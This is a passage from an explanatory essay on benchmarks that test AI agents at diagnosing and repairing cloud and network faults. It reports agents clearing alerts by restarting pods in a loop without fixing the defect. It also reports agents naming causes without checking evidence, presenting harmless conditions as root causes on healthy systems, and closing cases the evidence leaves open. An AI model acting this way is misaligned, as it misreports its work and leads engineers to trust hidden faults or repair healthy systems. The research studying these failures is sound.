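The stronger models were more accurate, but noise distracted them at least as easily. It lowered the diagnostic accuracy of Sonnet and GPT-5.4 by at least 10 points and Kimi's by only 2.3, although Kimi started with lower accuracy. All the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was investigating.

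Unfamiliar faults were much harder in the quiet version. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the 13 problems of new kinds. Codex managed 57.8% and 15.4%. The estimates for the new kinds are rough because there were only 13 problems, and Claude Code did better on them with noise (48.7%) than without.

One of the 13 was a failing disk that occasionally returned read errors. Stratus and Claude Code each tried it three times. They blamed the application's error handling, and no run proposed checking the disk. The read errors were real, but the evidence didn't support the cause they named. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both date from early 2026, so the strongest models of December may do better.

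### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also score well by guessing correctly. Lyu's team built Cloud-OpsBench to detect this. They injected 754 faults into real Kubernetes clusters and recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned, so every agent investigates the same incident. The agent chooses a component and a type of fault from a list. For each case, annotators listed the facts that an investigation has to establish, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion.

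In one case, a service can't find the program copies that should handle its requests, because it looks for a label that they don't carry. A complete investigation establishes three facts:

1. The service has no copies to send requests to.
2. It looks for a particular label.
3. The copies lack that label.

An agent can get the last two from separate queries or from one configuration file. If it reports a label mismatch without checking the copies' labels, its diagnosis counts as correct but its evidence counts as incomplete.

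GLM-5.1 had the highest accuracy on Online Boutique, at 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on both Online Boutique and the larger TrainTicket application, where its accuracy was the highest. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, or about 49% and 43% of its correct diagnoses.

The team checked whether the annotators had simply missed some valid routes. They examined 100 such investigations by GPT-5 and two other models:

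- In 73, the agent stopped at a telling log message and never checked the setting or resource behind it.
- In 22, the evidence still allowed other causes and the agent guessed.
- In five, the agent had found a valid route that the annotations lacked.

More accurate models were not always more thorough. On Online Boutique, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B had similar accuracy (0.68 and 0.72), but GPT-5 gathered complete evidence in 39% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5 used an average of 5.6 of the 20 steps allowed.

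The software around the model made a large difference. Lyu's team ran GLM-5.1 in a simple ReAct loop and in OpenAI's Codex, with up to 50 tool calls in each:

| GLM-5.1 | Correct, ReAct → Codex | Evidence complete, ReAct → Codex | Tokens per case, ReAct → Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 81% → 86% | 68% → 83% | 55,000 → 126,000 |
| TrainTicket | 55% → 67% | 38% → 81% | 129,000 → 205,000 |

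A company therefore doesn't have to wait for a better model to get more complete evidence, though it will pay for more tokens.

### Finding the service but not the path

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, tested whether agents could trace how a fault had spread. Since they had injected the faults themselves, they could follow each one forward from its cause to the symptom and record the true path. They report three averages for 11 models on a benchmark of 500 incidents:

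- In 20.7% of cases, the agent named exactly the right set of root causes.
- In 76.0%, it named at least one service that was a root cause, whatever else it named.
- In 61.5%, it also connected such a service to the symptom by a verified path.

The last two figures are shares of cases, not shares of agents as Lu and colleagues report. The difference between 76.0% and 61.5% means about one in five of the partly correct diagnoses lacked a valid path.

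The drop from 76.0% to 20.7% is larger. In more than half of all cases, the agent found a real cause but either missed another or added a wrong one. A wrong addition could do harm if an agent acts on its whole list, because it would try to repair a healthy service.

Coding agents have a similar problem. *DataTrace* cites a study in which, depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs reached a correct fix through chaotic or unverified steps. The models ranked differently on the quality of their process than on their pass rate.

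### Whether the missing evidence matters

An engineer woken at night would often act on one telling log message, and it seems unfair to hold an agent to a higher standard. Lyu's team accepts that such messages often point to the right fault. More checks also take time while customers wait.

Repairs can work even after a wrong diagnosis. In *SREGym*, they succeeded in 22% to 62% of those runs, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct diagnosis. The agent sometimes recognised a symptom and applied the usual fix, or saw that the failure continued and tried something else. For a quick, reversible action such as restarting a pod, repairing without a correct diagnosis may be good enough.

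But trial and error means more changes to the system. In the quiet version, Stratus with Sonnet made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. The extra attempts are harmless in a test cluster, but in a live shop each one could interrupt service for customers or need to be undone.

A restart can also hide the fault. According to *SREGym*, an agent could clear the alerts in 8 of 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench, by restarting pods in a loop without fixing the defect. In the shop, restarting checkout would empty the queue for a few seconds, but the new copy would load the same five-connection setting.

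Some repairs require a fact that the agent never collected. In one Cloud-OpsBench case, an agent correctly reported that a service was using the wrong port for its database. It had confirmed that port 34001 refused connections, but it never looked up which port the database used. The correct port was 3306, the usual one for that kind of database, so a guess would have worked. At a company that uses a different port, the same guess would put an invented setting into a live system.

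Other repairs depend on how the fault spread. *SREGym* includes a *metastable failure*, an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone:

1. Services give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and may retry it 30 times.
2. The system is already handling 3,000 requests a second when its processors slow down briefly.
3. Requests time out and the services send them again, which adds more load and causes more timeouts.
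4. The processors recover, but the retries keep the system overloaded.

An agent that correctly identifies the slow processors as the trigger will find nothing left to fix there. It has to break the cycle of retries, which requires understanding the path from the trigger to that cycle. In *SREGym*'s metastable problems, no agent identified both interacting causes.

Lyu's team wants agents to verify the faulty setting or resource directly before any repair. That is reasonable for a database failover but too strict for a pod restart. It makes more sense to require evidence in proportion to the harm a wrong action could do, as the cost rule does for confidence.

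### Reporting what the agent could not check

Incomplete evidence is less dangerous if the agent reports the gap, because an engineer can then run the missing check. Cloud-OpsBench can't measure how often agents do this, because each agent submits only a component and a fault type.

For example, an on-call agent's report could leave out that the system had blocked its search of the deployment records. The shop's engineer would then read "no other changes found" and have no reason to look for the 14:02 deploy. Ordinary software can prevent this by attaching a list of failed and empty queries to every report.

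### What would settle it

Settling this dispute requires an experiment that grades an agent's evidence and also lets the agent make repairs. Cloud-OpsBench grades the evidence but uses recordings, which an agent can't repair. SREGym allows repairs, but its checklist grades only the final diagnosis.

A combined test would put several generations of models into the same agent, give them the same live faults, grade their evidence and then let them attempt the repair. The agents should answer in their own words, because a list of permitted causes would keep them from inventing some causes. The test should also include faults that neither the model nor the agent's designers were prepared for, such as the failing disk.

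Waiting for better models would be a sensible plan if the newest ones gave incomplete evidence for only a few percent of their correct diagnoses, compared with nearly half for GPT-5, and if their wrong diagnoses named unsupported causes just as rarely. If incomplete evidence stayed common but repairs based on it worked as well as those based on complete evidence, the missing evidence would matter mainly to people who read the reports. If those repairs failed more often, companies would still need separate checks, even with a model that usually named the right cause.

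## Whether an agent can conclude that nothing is wrong

In OpenRCA, SREGym and Cloud-OpsBench, something is always broken. On-call engineers also get reports of outages that ended before anyone looked or that never happened. An agent that can't conclude that nothing is wrong will name a cause anyway, and may then try to repair a healthy system. Reporting a fault on a healthy system is called *over-diagnosis*.

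### Tests in which something is always broken

Suppose two agents receive a complaint that the shop's checkout is timing out. One measures checkout's response times before looking for a cause, while the other assumes the complaint is right and starts looking immediately. If checkout really is timing out, both can find that the connection pool is too small and get full marks. Their results differ only when the complaint is wrong, which never happens in a test made up entirely of real faults.

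*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduced NIKA, a benchmark of 640 incidents in emulated computer networks. The agent's first task is to decide whether the network is normal or anomalous. GPT-5 got this right 89% of the time, but every case was anomalous, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100%.

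NIKA can even penalise a correct answer. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) found in *SADE* that NIKA's software sometimes failed to inject a fault listed in the answer key. Their agent, also called SADE, got the lowest possible score in 17 of 39 development runs. Once they made sure that each fault was present, it got the highest score in all 39.

*SRE-Marathon* comes closer to real work. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, put agents in charge of a running application for 90 minutes, with only a stream of alerts to show whether an incident exists. But the main score is an average over the faults that the researchers injected. An agent that reports an imaginary incident loses nothing unless it also attempts a forbidden operation, which halves its score. (A separate measure counts repairs outside the affected services.)

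### FaulT-Bench

Largely the same team that built SADE then made a benchmark with healthy networks in it. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, used eight emulated networks and wrote 25 trouble tickets for each:

- Ten accurately describe the symptoms of a real fault.
- Nine report a fault on a healthy network.
- Three describe a real fault but blame a healthy device.
- Three describe a real fault but give the wrong cause.

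Of the 200 scenarios, 72 are on healthy networks. The researchers verified the relevant behaviour of each healthy network beforehand. They also documented deliberate restrictions, such as a rule that stops one office from reaching another, so that these would not count as faults.

They tested three agents. SADE and Claude Code both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but SADE also had troubleshooting guides and scanning scripts, so the difference between them shows the effect of those additions. The third was a ReAct agent on GPT-5. Each agent received the ticket and an overview of the network, and had the same 22 tools and at most 20 turns. With three attempts per scenario, this came to 1,800 runs. GPT-5-mini graded each diagnosis from 0 to 1, with 0.7 for getting it right and 0.3 for the explanation:

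| Ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| Blames the wrong device | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Gives the wrong cause | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.850 | 0.911 |
| Reports a fault on a healthy network | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.820 |

Misleading tickets clearly lowered scores only when the network was healthy. When something was broken, such as a stopped routing program or a blocked port, an agent could observe symptoms that contradicted the reporter's theory.

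### From harmless condition to root cause

On healthy networks, SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it answered, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. In these runs, the agents had usually found the evidence against the complaint in the ticket. One ticket says that an office's gateway (the router that connects it to the rest of the network) drops out for a few seconds at random, but test messages to the gateway all get through. According to Tseng and colleagues, the agents disproved complaints like this and then kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition to present as the root cause.

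In the shop, an agent making this mistake would measure checkout, find it fast, notice the backup on db-2 and blame it for timeouts that are not happening, even though every record in its report would be real. An agent can also create its own symptom. In an example from Lyu's team, an agent probes a service on the wrong port and treats the failed connection as part of the outage.

The agents had no standard for deciding that a system is healthy. Dalal and colleagues give a similar explanation for the false alarms in their healthy shop, which is that raw telemetry does not record the absence of a fault.

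### Vague complaints

The researchers rewrote each of the 72 false complaints in five ways to see how the wording of a ticket affects the diagnosis, and ran each version twice on the same healthy networks. An identifier here is something an agent can look up, such as an address or a device name.

| Version of the ticket | Identifiers | Average score | Reported a fault | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
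| Standard: technical, suspects a cause | 3.2 | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |
| Naive: non-technical, insists on a cause | 2.1 | 0.820 | 16% | 9% |
| Naive, but unsure of the cause | 2.1 | 0.638 | 35% | 19% |
| Naive, unsure and without identifiers | 0 | 0.497 | 47% | 22% |
| Novice: apologetic, names no cause | 1.9 | 0.675 | 31% | 11% |
| Novice with a demanding tone | 1.9 | 0.714 | 28% | 13% |

A demanding tone from the reporter slightly reduced over-diagnosis, from 31% to 28%. Removing the identifiers raised it from 35% to 47% overall, and to 74% for Claude Code. The researchers conclude that checkable detail matters more than the reporter's confidence.

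That is right about tone, but the biggest change came when the naive reporter stopped insisting that a particular router port was failing, even though every identifier stayed in place. Over-diagnosis rose from 16% to 35% overall, with Claude Code going from 7% to 51% and SADE only from 20% to 28%. The researchers attribute the rise to the loss of a definite claim that an agent could test and refute. "Checkable detail" therefore has to include a definite claim as well as names and addresses.

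An incident form with fields for what failed, where and when would probably prevent some false diagnoses. An agent could also ask the reporter for these details, which the benchmark did not allow. Agents that start from an automatic alert usually already have a host, a metric and a time, so the figures for vague tickets may overstate the problem for them. The researchers wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain, and nobody knows how often real complaints are this vague.

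### Runs without an answer

The over-diagnosis rates leave out every run in which the agent used up its 20 turns without submitting a diagnosis. Claude Code did this more often than the others, so counting all the runs changes the comparison:

| Share of all runs on healthy networks | Reported a fault | Reported no fault | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ticket: SADE | 24% | 74% | 3% |
| Standard ticket: ReAct | 15% | 81% | 3% |
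| Standard ticket: Claude Code | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| No identifiers: SADE | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| No identifiers: ReAct | 41% | 51% | 8% |
| No identifiers: Claude Code | 38% | 13% | 49% |

On standard tickets, Claude Code and ReAct correctly concluded that nothing was wrong with the network equally often. On tickets without identifiers, Claude Code's figure fell from 74% to 38%, slightly below ReAct's, but it gave the right answer in only about one run in eight.

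An unanswered run does less harm than a false diagnosis because it doesn't send anyone to repair a healthy router. It is still much less useful than a deliberate abstention, since the engineer gets no account of what the agent checked. Unanswered runs were also expensive, making up 9% of runs across the original and rewritten tickets but 23% of the $1,525 the team spent.

### Well-grounded false alarms

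SADE's results show that the agent that is best at citing evidence can also raise the most false alarms, which casts doubt on the hope that grounding will prevent hallucinated decisions. On healthy networks, SADE had the highest reasoning score of the three agents (0.933, compared with 0.892 for Claude Code and 0.845 for ReAct) but also the most over-diagnosis. A third of the reasoning score measures whether observations in the agent's log support its main claims, and the rest covers the logic of its inferences and whether it considered what it needed to. The scores are averages that include runs in which SADE was right, so they don't prove that its false diagnoses were well supported.

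The way SADE decides to stop may explain this:

1. It tests whether every machine can reach every other.
2. If it finds no symptom, it scans the whole network, from the links between machines up to the services running on them.
3. It assigns each symptom to one of 12 families of faults and runs the tests for that family.
4. It reports a fault as soon as the results match a known pattern. It may report "no anomaly" only after the full scan.

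A single match is enough to report a fault, so the agent can conclude that a network is healthy only if every test finds nothing. The 12 families contain about 40 patterns. If each pattern wrongly matched a healthy network just 0.7% of the time (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, at least one would match in 1 − 0.993⁴⁰ = 24% of runs. SADE has a guide for comparing a signal with normal behaviour, but that evidently wasn't enough. Its designers developed it on NIKA, where a false alarm on a healthy network could not count against it.

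The extra scanning is still valuable when something is broken. SADE detected a fault in 85% of 523 NIKA incidents, compared with 67% for Claude Code on the same model. In one incident, a filter blocked port 53, which computers use to look up names. The ReAct agent got mixed results from its lookups, took them for a temporary problem and reported no anomaly, while SADE found the filter. A company therefore needs to know both the share of real faults an agent misses and the share of healthy systems it calls faulty. Making an agent more likely to answer "healthy" would reduce false alarms but increase missed faults.

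### When the prompt asks for advice

The type of request may make a model less careful. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six business scenarios in which two things happened together but nothing showed that one caused the other. In one, staff wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. For each scenario, one prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, and another gave the same facts and asked for advice to use at a management meeting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each prompt ten times, giving 480 answers.

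An answer counted as cautious if it raised a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a control group. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the advice. Most of the cautious advice came from one scenario, whose prompt asked how to judge the matter. The prompts in the other five scenarios asked for a recommendation or for help in justifying one, and only one of the 200 answers to them was cautious. In a second experiment, Okumura asked the models to reconsider each piece of advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and 73.3% to 100% of the revised answers were cautious.

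The models could evidently detect the problem but rarely mentioned it unless asked. The experiment probably overstates the effect of the advisory role, because only the academic prompt included an explicit question about causes. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded all the answers, including its own, and every prompt was in Japanese. None of the scenarios involved an outage. Even so, an instruction to find the root cause and post a summary for the team resembles the advice prompt. A separate request to test whether there is a fault at all would take little extra work.

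### What would justify "no fault found"

Failing to find a cause is weak evidence that a system is healthy, because an agent that looks in the wrong place will also find nothing. A report of "no fault found" should meet four conditions.

The agent has to test the reported symptom itself. In the port 53 case, every machine could reach every other, and only a test of the blocked port could expose the fault. For the shop, this means placing a test order instead of just checking that checkout is running. Intermittent faults also need enough tests. Suppose a gateway is down for three seconds in every ten minutes, or 0.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it with probes at random moments, an agent needs n probes, where 0.995ⁿ = 0.05. That is about 600, so five successful probes prove almost nothing. (In FaulT-Bench, an agent that cleared the gateway after five probes would still be marked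 right.)

It also has to cover the components that could produce the symptom, which for the shop are web, checkout, orders-db and db-2. The more credible the complaint, the more this matters. Suppose 80% of such complaints are genuine, the agent's checks catch 95% of real faults, and a healthy system always passes. After a clean result, the chance that a fault remains is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 17%.

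A further check that catches 95% of what the first ones missed would lower this to 1%.

An agent needs to compare anything odd it finds, such as the shop's daily backup, with a healthy period. The agents that over-diagnosed in FaulT-Bench needed this comparison most. A company can help by listing its deliberate restrictions, as the researchers did. The comparison fails if the fault began before the supposedly healthy period, so a complaint about a weeks-old problem needs an older baseline.

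Finally, agents have to treat missing telemetry as unknown, because they easily mistake it for a sign that the system is healthy. SADE handles one such case well. When a reachability test returns "unknown" because a machine could not look up a name, SADE repeats the test with the numerical address, which shows whether the fault is in the name lookup or in the connection.

### Reporting health or leaving the case open

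Together, these conditions separate four outcomes:

| What the agent has established | What it should report |
|---|---|
| The symptom is real and the evidence identifies a cause | The fault and its cause |
| The symptom is real but the evidence doesn't identify a cause | A fault with an undetermined cause |
| The symptom was absent at the reported time and all four conditions hold | No fault found, with the tests and the period they cover |
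| The complaint is too vague to test, or records from that time are missing | Undetermined, with a list of what is missing |

An agent should abstain when it has no records from the time of a reported fault. If a customer reports timeouts at 14:03 and the agent first measures checkout at 15:00, a fast response shows only that checkout is healthy at 15:00. The agent can't rule out a fault at 14:03, so it should leave the system alone and ask for the missing records or hand the case to a person.

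Models often close a case when the evidence does not establish a cause. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) gave models the evidence from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. Investigators had been unable to determine the cause in 41 of the 64 test cases, but Gemini 3.8 Flash closed 17 of those 41. The researchers also removed the evidence that supported the official conclusion from 23 cases with a known cause, and Gemini still closed 93% of them.

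Training can make a model more cautious, even in cases where it should reach a conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on example investigations, some of which ended without a conclusion. The model closed 26% of cases when the key evidence was missing and 52% when the same amount of other evidence was missing. But it closed only 45% of the cases that it should have closed. Another version, trained without the inconclusive examples, never left a case open.

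Models without such training vary widely in how often they abstain. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), the model Luna declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 incidents, mostly those with few or no traces, while Haiku gave an answer in 85 of 90.

It seems safer to enforce the four conditions in ordinary code. The code would accept "no fault found" only if the report included a test result for each condition. Otherwise, it would change the report to "undetermined" and list the missing results. The list matters because the small model that Bi and colleagues trained identified the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open.
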